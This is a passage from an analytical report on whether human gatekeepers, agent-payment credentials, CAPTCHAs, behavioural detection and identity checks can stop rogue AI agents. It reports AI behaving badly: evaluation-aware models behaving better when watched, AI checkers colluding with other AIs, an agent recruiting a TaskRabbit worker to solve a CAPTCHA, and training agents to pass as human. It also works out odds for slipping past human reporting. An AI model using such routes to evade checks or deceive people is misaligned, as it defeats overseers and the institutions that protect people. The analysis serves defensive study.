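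Doubters can reasonably question whether a report stops anything. Police who receive a vague tip about an odd delivery job may do nothing. If the authorities act on only half the reports, a reporting rate of 4% has the same effect as one of 2%, and the agent's chance of getting through four steps goes back up from 10% to 26%. An AI that can run many copies of itself may also survive the loss of one. Ten separate attempts with a 10% chance each would produce at least one success about 65% of the time, if a report against one did not expose the others.

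The agent may also be able to skip steps. If software can handle two of the four without help, its chance rises from 10% to about 31% with *r* = 0.04. A human criminal using an agent can also remove a step by supplying a genuine bank account from the start. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable usually has several routes to whatever it needs, so a person who blocks one achieves little.

### Why the safeguard might weaken as models improve

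In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs". Boxing means confining an AI to a closed system with restricted contact with the outside world. He compares a superintelligence to an air conditioner shown to somebody in the thirteenth century. Even with the full design, they would not understand why the air came out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody then knew. People also understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis show. A much more intelligent system might influence people in ways they would not understand even if they watched it happen.

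That is an argument by analogy, and nobody knows whether such powerful methods exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion suggests they do not. But an agent could improve its odds without anything like hypnosis, by writing a more believable job advertisement or choosing people who are less likely to ask questions. If this raised agreement from 5% to 10% and cut reporting from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through four steps would rise from 26% to 68%. Better software would also remove some steps, as with CAPTCHAs.

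Yudkowsky also doubts that a good record with today's models is much evidence about later ones. Some problems may first appear when an AI is capable enough to defeat the people in charge of it, and by then a single failure could be fatal. In the interview with Mounk, Soares adds that AI systems have begun to notice when they are being tested and behave better when they do. A sufficiently capable AI that expected people to stop it would have a reason to wait until they no longer could.

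This part of the view is hard to test, because people who hold it can explain away years of apparently successful safeguards. In the meantime, researchers could check whether newer models get more people to agree to improper requests and whether fewer people report them, as we would expect if the safeguard weakens as models become more capable.

Mounk objects that people are watching AI develop and could stop it when they saw danger, whereas no creator stood over early humans as they progressed from campfires to microchips. People would have a better chance of stopping it if progress were slow and the AI needed physical resources that it could not yet obtain. Soares replies that the speed of progress is uncertain but has little bearing on whether a superintelligence could win a fight with humanity, and that people have already seen warning signs without switching the systems off. This reply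 is persuasive about superintelligence, but Mounk's point mostly holds for the period before it, when speed determines how long banks and governments have to improve their checks.

Defenders can use better AI models too. A bank could have software read every new application closely, without tiring as human gatekeepers do, and a hiring platform could compare jobs that no single worker would connect. A courier's own AI assistant might recognise a common fraud and suggest reporting it. In the model, each of these measures either raises *r* or limits the number of requests.

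Defenders also have to avoid bothering too many honest customers. Suppose that one job in 100,000 belongs to a harmful project, and a screening system catches 90% of those jobs but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them. If a better model wrongly flagged only one honest job in 10,000, about one flag in 12 would be correct, which a team could realistically investigate. Better screening could therefore make an impractical check useful, even if it caught no more harmful jobs.

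Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that defenders could rely on such help against a superintelligence. *AGI Ruin* argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems could cooperate against people, so an AI checker might let another AI's harmful plan through in return for a share of the gains. In the book, according to SuperSummary, humanity fights Sable's virus by devoting the world's advanced chips to Sable-mini, a model that Sable secretly designed. Soares accepts that it matters whether other powerful AI systems remain under human control, and says that the argument depends heavily on people being unable to control them.

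This makes a human fraudster quite a different danger from a superintelligence. A fraudster's agent and a bank's screening model may be equally capable, and there is no particular reason to expect them to cooperate. The bank also sees far more transactions than the fraudster does. Against a superintelligence, the bank would need to be confident that its own AI was still working for the bank.

Soares does not think disaster is inevitable. In the interview, he says humanity could still shut AI down if it prepared, but that this will become harder as advanced chips spread around the world. He would be surprised if people could contain an AI that surpassed the best humans at every mental task, thought a thousand times faster, and ran on computers nobody knew about. He therefore urges lawmakers to act before that point to preserve the ability to shut AI down.

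## The case for making agents traceable instead of requiring a person

Defenders and doubters of human chokepoints disagree about how much a person at a checkpoint can stop. A third group thinks it is more useful to ask who is responsible for the agent. If a shop, bank or court can find out whose agent placed an order and what its owner allowed it to do, a person doesn't have to confirm the order.

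*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with drivers. Driving lessons make roads safer, but so do traffic lights, and number plates let the authorities link a car to a driver. The paper's equivalent of a number plate is identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. In an imaginary company where agents do most of the work, each agent would have at least one human who could answer for what it did without having to approve every action.

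The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues also propose a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can serve different people. If an agent splits a task among sub-agents, their identifiers could be traced back to the original agent. In the home internet hypothetical, this could connect the seventeen copies to the assistant that created them.

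*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent's credentials also include its limits. A website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. For example, a user buying a flight through an agent could paste a credit card number into its instructions and tell it to stick to a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the agent followed it. The paper would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit limit.

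In payments, such checks are called "know your agent". They aim to establish which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. They are becoming urgent for shops because agents already buy things for ordinary customers. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent in 40 days and that its purchases averaged over $200.

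Payment and technology firms have taken up the idea, and they have a commercial interest in it. A card network earns fees when an agent pays by card and may earn nothing when it pays another way. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, is open about the business opportunity. The head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, cites a forecast in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions worldwide by 2030.

 

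Customers are warier. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. To win over the rest, firms have to make delegation look safe. They also lose money on fraud and disputes, so they have their own reasons to want tracing that works. But their schemes mostly address disputed purchases, which are a small part of what people fear from AI agents.

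### Buying one pair of shoes

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed example. Google launched it in 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, and transferred it to the FIDO Alliance in 2026. Launch descriptions mention "intent" and "cart" mandates, while the current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the user buys and a Payment Mandate for how they pay.

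A mandate is a cryptographically signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The record is signed with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed it. The check fails if anyone later changes even one digit of the price.

Suppose the potter wants work shoes for under $120 and asks an agent to buy them by Friday. If the potter stays at the screen, the purchase roughly follows AP2's *Flow Examples*. The agent adds a $112 pair to the basket and goes to the checkout. The shop signs a record of the basket to signal that it will supply those shoes on those terms. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. The potter reads the order there and confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with the potter's key.

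The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment and might be a digital wallet, then checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same basket. The processor can do this because the Payment Mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents that would be different for a different basket.

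According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the potter's bank can also learn that an agent is involved and ask the potter to confirm the payment in its banking app. This would help a bank apply the separate limits for agents that Denton proposes. But the protocol adds fairly little when the potter is at the screen. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace it in that case.

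### When the buyer is away

AP2 is more useful when the potter signs on Monday and leaves the agent to buy later. The agent must first state its understanding of the request, and the potter confirms it. Because there is no basket yet, the potter signs "open" mandates that set conditions for the purchase. The open Checkout Mandate can list acceptable products and permitted shops, and the open Payment Mandate can set a budget and specify which cards the agent may use. Both mandates also contain the agent's public key, which ties the permission to that agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

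On Thursday, one of the listed pairs drops to $112. The shop signs the basket as before, but now the agent completes "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks that the shoes and the shop are on the potter's lists, and the credential provider checks that the price is within the budget. A $135 pair should fail the budget check however good the agent's reasons for choosing it, because AP2 requires ordinary code to run the check and treats the agent as a potential attacker. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the conditions can bring the potter back to approve the final order.

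Code can only check conditions that someone has stated precisely. In AP2's example, the buyer will accept one pair of shoes in either a red or a blue style, plus one pair of socks, and the code rejects a basket that contains both styles of shoe. The code could not check whether shoes were comfortable enough to stand in all day. The agent has to turn that wish into a list of products before the potter signs, and none of the later checks will catch a poor list.

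How much a mandate proves also depends on whose key signs it. In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs in the potter's place, and the shop accepts this because the company is on a list of trusted providers. The mandate then proves only that the company vouches for the potter's consent, which is weaker evidence than the potter's own signature, especially if the potter's complaint is against the company.

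The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not settle who should bear the loss. It also does not cover purchases in which one shopping agent passes its authority to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one approach to this problem, using credentials that cannot gain permissions as agents pass them on. An agent with permission to spend $120 could not authorise a helper to spend $200.

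### What the card networks' schemes prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies the agent. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs its request to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that the shop or its web provider compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. The request can also show whether the customer already has an account with the shop. Its "agent intent" field indicates that a trusted agent wants to view or buy a product, but doesn't prove that the agent's owner asked for it.

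Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove that an agent has its owner's permission. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines the customer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how a user gives permission, and Verifiable Intent supplies evidence of it that banks, networks and shops can each check. Mastercard's project page, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, describes it as a draft, version 0.1.

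The third scheme comes from EMVCo, a technical body owned by card networks that writes the specifications for chip cards. Its draft framework of September 2026 deals with permission that covers a series of payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If the agent makes four purchases of $80, each is within the limit by itself, but the fourth brings the total to $320. EMVCo (2026) proposes "Intent Services", a shared record that shops, banks and networks could consult before, during and after a payment. EMVCo may add know-your-agent features later. For now the draft is out for consultation, and nobody has to adopt it.

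| Scheme | Does it prove which agent is acting? | Does it prove the user's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Partly, through the agent's key when the user is absent | Yes, for one purchase or a set of conditions |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, as an agent that Visa has approved | No |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Partly, through a credential that the agent presents | Yes, with a link to the user's identity |
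| EMVCo's draft framework | Not yet | Yes, including whether it is still in force |

A shop that wants both kinds of proof would therefore have to combine schemes. Even then, Birch argues, card networks can show that an agent is on their register but do not by themselves offer proof of who is behind it that is legally recognised and usable anywhere.

### Permission without understanding

A valid signature shows that the potter gave permission, but not that the potter understood what it allowed. People often agree to terms they have not read, and a list of conditions is harder to picture than a pair of shoes in a basket. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, also points out that the protocol secures the signed mandates but not the information that shapes them, such as catalogue data.

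Supporters can reply that a click on "buy" doesn't prove understanding either, and leaves much less evidence. AP2 at least makes the agent repeat the order and shows it on a screen the agent does not control. This is a good answer for shoes, which the potter can probably send back, but it is less convincing for a purchase that nobody can undo. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which are ways to void or reverse an agent's actions, but these also depend on the action being reversible.

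A different problem with a broad permission is that the person decides only once, in advance. If the potter signs a mandate to buy whatever the shop needs this month for up to $2,000, that one approval may cover dozens of purchases the potter never sees. A draft on the website of the IETF, the internet standards body, notes that Verifiable Intent's conditions cover the transaction but not the state of the world when the agent acts. If a flood closes the pop-up shop on Wednesday, an order for new shelves on Thursday may still meet every condition.

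Owners can limit this risk with short expiry times and narrow lists, and shops can ask them to confirm. The sample open mandate in AP2's documentation lasts only an hour. But tighter limits require the owner to step in more often, and an owner who has to approve every basket gains little from delegating. Owners of traceable agents still have to trade convenience against control, but each can choose the balance and have other firms enforce it.

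That enforcement limits the damage when an agent goes wrong. If a $120 budget is properly checked, the loss can't exceed $120, even if the agent completely misunderstands its task. In Denton's example of the $31 eggs, a shop and a credential provider that used AP2 would have refused the order without a mandate that covered it, but they would have accepted it if the journalist had earlier signed a broad mandate for groceries.

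### Agents outside the register

Dishonest owners have little reason to register an agent. Even an honest owner's agent may use an ordinary checkout with the owner's card, where it looks like a normal customer to the shop. Birch reports that Mastercard allows only registered agents to transact, but such a rule is easiest to apply to agents that identify themselves.

Chan and colleagues hope to attract agents with better service. A website could require an identifier to use a separate channel with simpler pages and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that this might work only for a while, because agents would need the channel less as they got better at using human websites. If few agents used it, monitoring would miss much of what agents did.

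Registration can also give people false confidence. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An agent's credential has the same weakness if nobody has properly checked the agent's owner. Birch calls a credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" when the chain of authority behind it begins with a shell company.

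Know your agent therefore still depends on know your customer (KYC). Somebody has to establish that the person or company at the start of the chain exists and controls the agent. Under the third view, a gatekeeper no longer approves each action, but there is still an account holder. This approach therefore does no more than KYC to stop a willing fraudster, such as the potter who sells mugs that do not exist.

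An agent with no owner is harder to deal with. It could not get a valid mandate honestly, so shops that required one would refuse to sell to it.

An untraceable agent could still deal with anyone who did not insist on traceability. Tracing also helps mostly after the event. A bank can refund a bad purchase, but finding the owner of an agent that helped cause a deadly epidemic would not undo the deaths. Nor would making someone liable deter the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

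Tracing agents also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues accept that it could expose people to harassment or discourage whistleblowers, and they do not recommend identity binding for every use of agents. Firms can limit the loss of privacy by sharing less. Under AP2, for instance, the potter's budget belongs in the Payment Mandate, which is meant for the firms that handle the payment, so the shop need not learn that the potter would have paid $120. If a website only needs to know that a real person is behind an agent, a personhood credential could prove this without revealing the person's name.

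### Standards that do not work together

An agent's credentials are useful only to those who can read them. Munday's 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, describes a fragmented market in which some identity standards work only with particular card schemes. Payment protocols also differ between cards and stablecoins. Munday, who works in the Bank's Distributed Ledger Technology Lab but gives a personal view, expects agents to need a common way to use online checkouts, whatever the underlying payment system.

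The potter could run into this problem with the shoes. Under UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for them. If the shop selling the cheapest pair hasn't declared support, the agent must buy elsewhere or buy without a mandate, which leaves no signed record to check.

Fragmentation also makes it harder to stop a harmful agent. If one network removes an agent from its register, another may have no record of the removal, and investigators may have to match several identifiers to follow one agent across services.

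The industry is responding by trying to connect the standards. TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026) reports that Ant International, a payments firm, has begun work with the two card networks on a shared framework. The FIDO Alliance now hosts both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, and EMVCo says it is working with the alliance. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) considers a single winner unlikely, but these efforts may make the schemes compatible.

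A shared register would be easier to use, but it would concentrate power in its operator, who could see which agents were active and cut any of them off. Farrell and Newman found the same two powers in global networks. The operator could quickly stop a dangerous agent, but could also shut out a small developer whose agent competes with the operator's partners, so it matters who can appeal against a refusal and to whom.

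Munday leaves open whether a central authority should mandate agent identity, but states that those who deploy agents remain legally responsible for what the agents do. The owner is responsible even if the agent has no credential, but a credential makes it easier for an injured party to find the owner and prove what the owner allowed.

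## Can websites still tell an agent from a person?

A website that wants to keep out agents without credentials has to work out for itself whether a visitor is a person, usually when the visitor opens an account.

Sites use two kinds of check. A CAPTCHA, such as the packaging supplier's traffic-light puzzle, tests whether the visitor can solve it. The other kind runs in the background. The site, or a security firm it pays, examines the visitor's device, the internet connection and its history of abuse, and behaviour such as mouse movements. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores each visit without showing a puzzle.

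Websites often combine CAPTCHAs with background checks on traffic. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a site that shows a CAPTCHA when traffic resembles that of a crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk. An agent that passes the background check may therefore never see a CAPTCHA it would have failed.

### How often agents solve the puzzles

In May 2025, people were still much better than AI agents at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out distorted text and simple image recognition because basic software could already solve them. People succeeded 93.3% of the time. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o3, succeeded 40.0% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each managed 25.0%. Each agent tried each puzzle type once, so o3's score appears to rest on eight successes out of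 20, and a five-point gap between two models may reflect a single puzzle.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro again, alongside two newer models, on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, a system found on real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The study had 75 trials in all and no human comparison. Roundtable builds systems to verify that users are human, so the researchers have a commercial interest in how well CAPTCHAs appear to work.

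Designers can still make puzzles that defeat general-purpose models. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) introduced tasks that an agent mostly cannot solve from a single screenshot and a little reasoning. According to the project page, people solved 98.8% of them, while the best model, GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%. Running GPT-5.2 cost $6.02 per puzzle, so the researchers tested it on only 135 of the 519 puzzles.

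However, a puzzle only protects the websites that use it. MirrorCAPTCHA, another 2026 benchmark, has 1,000 puzzles of 18 types and gives more weight to the types most common on real sites. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *CaptchaArena* that every agent that ran on a popular browser-control framework scored zero on six of the types. They attribute this partly to the framework, which cannot make some fine movements that certain puzzles need.

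By June 2026, one general-purpose model scored close to what people had scored in other tests. Song and colleagues gave eight models ten types of puzzle on a clean page, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%. The weakest, Qwen-Max, solved 9.4%. The researchers don't report a human score or the number of puzzles each model attempted.

They also placed the puzzles on cluttered pages. For eight of the ten types, they then required, along with the right answer, a record of the agent's clicks and drags consistent with actually solving the puzzle. The three strongest models scored as follows.

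| Model | Ten types, clean page | Ten types, cluttered page | Eight types, right answer only | Eight types, right answer and valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Opus ranked first at finding answers but fell to third once the record counted. Without a human baseline, it is unclear how many people the record check would also have turned away, which a website would need to know before using such a check.

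The September 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues is much larger, with 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people tested for comparison scored 94.1%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and GPT-5.4 49.4%. The researchers also trained a small open model on similar puzzles, which raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Part of that improvement came from submitting answers more often, since the untrained model had submitted one in only about a fifth of its attempts.

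So a small model with the right training can match a much more general one. But the trained model's skill did not transfer well to Halligan, a separate set based on puzzle types from real websites, where it solved only 20.0%.

None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, so the best current agents would probably score higher on the same puzzles than the published results show.

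### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.4 solved 70.0% of the puzzles in the June test and 49.4% in the September one. Much of the variation comes from the type of puzzle. In September, it passed every puzzle that required holding down a button but only 9% of those that required adding up dice. In June, four of the eight models read distorted text perfectly. A website that relies on a type that these models solve easily has almost no barrier against them, whatever their average score.

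Harder puzzles stop agents more often, but people struggle with them too. On the five types that Song and colleagues made harder, Opus's average fell from 98% to 62%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 74% to 24%. The two people in the September test solved only 83.0% of the dice puzzles and 73.5% of the puzzles that involved selecting patches of an image. No model solved more than 12.5% of the patch puzzles, so that type separates people from agents very well, but it would also turn away about a quarter of attempts by people.

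Retries matter as much as skill. In Roundtable's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fewer than half of the puzzles of each type, yet it got through 60% of its trials because it could try several puzzles in each trial. An agent with a 20% chance of passing each puzzle has a 67% chance of passing at least one in five independent tries.

Real failures are less independent than that. Before its final stage of training, the small model in the September test solved 70.5% of puzzles in one attempt and 86.0% within five. If the attempts had been independent, its success rate within five would have been above 99%. The model failed some puzzles on every attempt but could usually solve the others with a retry. A site can limit retries only if it recognises that the same visitor has come back.

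Time limits affect slow models most. GPT-5 did badly in Roundtable's test largely because it reasoned for so long, and corrected itself so often, that the puzzles expired. The June test allowed 20 minutes per puzzle. On the Next-Gen puzzles, models with heavy reasoning took 16 to 77 minutes, compared with 31 seconds for people. A tight limit would stop those models today, but faster models may soon meet it, and it may also shut out some people with disabilities.

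Page clutter had an uneven effect. It cost Opus about 11 percentage points and GPT-5.4 nothing.

A low score for general-purpose agents also doesn't mean that a puzzle keeps software out. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a test by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of ten puzzles, taking 67 seconds, while a simple program written only for that type of puzzle solved all ten in a small fraction of a second. And no puzzle stops an agent that can get a person to solve it, as GPT-4 did through TaskRabbit in 2023.

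### Telling agents apart by their behaviour

If agents increasingly give the right answers, a site can look at how they reach those answers. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues tried this with 30 short tasks in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026). Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* calls the set CogCAPTCHA30 because it combines the original CAPTCHA with 29 classic tasks from cognitive psychology. In one task, participants repeat a list of digits. People typically remember the start and end of a list better than the middle, so the positions of a participant's mistakes provide information that the total score does not.

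The researchers compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents, 50 each for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts sessions into human and agent, on measures of behaviour. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect classification gives 1. On the 13 tasks with indistinguishable scores, the average AUC was 0.88 using behaviour and 0.55 using scores alone.

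An AUC of 0.88 is strong evidence of a difference, but a busy website would need a more accurate classifier. One with that score might catch 80% of agents while wrongly flagging 20% of people. If 50 of a site's 1,000 visitors were agents, it would catch 40 of them and flag 190 people, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The site could improve accuracy by combining several tasks, but each can take up to a minute, and customers will not complete many.

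Agents can also learn to behave more like people. Rmus and colleagues tested this on text versions of three tasks. They trained some models to copy individual human choices and others to match the overall patterns that the classifier would measure. A classifier then judged the sessions. It had mistaken the untrained frontier agents for people at most 20% of the time. For the trained models, the average share of sessions that it classified as human depended heavily on what it measured:

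| Training | Same task, patterns targeted by the second method | Same task, other patterns | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Matching human patterns | 66% | 39% | 20% |

When the training targeted exactly what the classifier measured, the largest model passed as human in 90.5% of its sessions. This advantage shrank when the classifier used other patterns and almost vanished on a different task. Sites can therefore still tell agents from people mainly when whoever trains the agent does not know what the site will measure. The small CAPTCHA model was similarly weak on unfamiliar puzzles.

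This favours sites that keep changing their tests. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically, but each would need fresh data from people to show what normal behaviour looks like. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, which gives them a stake in the approach. Their participants came from a single recruitment site, and the researchers do not know whether the training results would hold for tasks richer than text.

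*CogArena* (October 2026), a benchmark of browser-based psychology experiments, supports the basic finding that agents can complete an experiment without reproducing the patterns people reliably show. But the paper also warns that an agent can already sign up for an online study, pass its attention checks and submit plausible answers without current detection methods catching it.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that a detector analysing mouse behaviour in the background identified 100% of agent sessions at all five levels of attempted evasion. The signal came from the software that controls the browser, not from the model itself, so the detector may stop working if that software changes.

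Google's reCAPTCHA v3, a widely used system, did much worse in a case described in *Guilty until proven human*, by Agrawal, one of the CogCAPTCHA30 researchers. It rated OpenAI's Operator agent as human with high confidence, although the agent's behaviour was plainly mechanical. Agrawal thinks that such systems mostly assess browsers, internet addresses, cookies and traffic, and hardly consider behaviour. One example does not establish an error rate, but it fits a basic difficulty with background signals. An agent working in the potter's usual browser shares the potter's device, connection and cookies, so a check that relies on them will accept the agent too.

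### Proof that a person exists

A site could instead ask for a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and unique person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). Suppose the potter visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows in person that they are human and have not already received a credential. The issuer then puts one on the potter's phone. When the packaging supplier's site asks for proof, the phone sends a cryptographic message showing that it holds a valid credential, without revealing who the potter is.

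The supplier also receives a code that is always the same for this potter on its site but different on every other site. This lets the supplier refuse to open a second account for the same person, but it cannot track the potter by comparing codes with other sites. The system's security depends on the fact that AI systems cannot readily turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

The best-known system of this kind in use is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. A device called an Orb scans a person's irises, and the system checks that they have not enrolled before. Ordinary websites still rarely require such proof at sign-up.

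The main weakness is that a real person can lend or sell a credential. It proves that somebody once qualified for it, but someone or something else may be using it now. The potter, who wants the agent to open the account, may find it convenient to lend the credential. A rogue agent would need to find only one willing holder.

Credentials are much better at limiting how many accounts an agent can open than at stopping it from opening one. Because each person gets one account per site, an agent that wants 1,000 accounts on a site needs the help of 1,000 people. At the illustrative rates used earlier (5% of people agree to a request and 2% report it), the agent would have to ask about 20,000 people, and about 400 would report it. For a single account, it would need about 20 requests and would probably not be reported. An open market in credentials would weaken this protection, since the agent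 could approach only people who had already offered theirs for sale.

Issuers could make credentials expire quickly or require a new face scan at each use, so that a seller would have to keep cooperating with the buyer. But the privacy protections make sold credentials hard to spot. If a buyer used one credential to open accounts on a hundred sites in an hour, each site would see only a single new customer.

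### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website that recognises an agent may still struggle to get a court to keep it out. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant's use of customers' accounts on Amazon.com, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr.

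A district judge in California sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred the assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). By early April, Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported that the order was on hold during the appeal. On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), an opinion by Judge Smith.

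The case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to "whoever" intentionally does so without permission. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that the court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool, however advanced. The requests to Amazon came from the user's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. It was therefore the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity.

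Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left the panel's decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

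The ruling concerned a temporary order under the federal act and a similar California law. It did not establish a general right to send agents shopping, or decide whether using an agent breaks a shop's terms. The reasoning also depended on the user's browser making the requests, so a court could reach a different result for an agent that contacts the shop from its developer's servers.

The ruling also does not require Amazon to admit agents. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store. Shops can most easily block agents that identify themselves, and if they use that information mainly to turn agents away, developers will have less reason to make their agents identifiable.

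## Can an agent get money and computers without a person's identity?

An agent that gets onto a website still has to pay for much of what it wants, and ordinary payments need an account holder whom a bank has identified. If an agent could get money and rent servers without such a person, it could keep running after its owner tried to stop it, and Denton's financial chokepoint would not apply to it. It might pass an identity check under a false name, or use money that needs no account. Most agents have no reason to try either, because their owners let them use an account.

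### What an identity check establishes

A KYC check establishes that a customer exists and that the applicant is that customer. *Horizon Scan*, a 2025 paper on AI and deepfakes from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, repeats the rule that firms must use "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources". The check does not establish who will operate the account afterwards, so the bank's file would still be accurate if the potter passed the check and then gave the agent the password.

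When somebody applies online, software typically examines a photo of an identity document, compares the portrait on it with a selfie, and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for each of these tasks, and the document checkers did worst. The department tested seven of them on genuine documents from Maryland and California and on fakes that its investigators' laboratory helped supply. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

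Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best document checker accepted 0.88% of the fakes, while another accepted 13.79%. This gap matters because an applicant rejected by one bank can try the next. If ten banks each had an independent 13.79% chance of accepting a forgery, at least one would accept it 77% of the time. At 0.88%, the figure would be about 8%. Real banks are less independent, since those that buy the same product will tend to make the same mistakes.

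Face checks did better. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the department used 1,632 volunteers to test 16 products that compare a selfie with an identity document, and ten met the minimum standard. The best of 18 products that check for a live person accepted none of the attacks but turned away 6% of genuine users.

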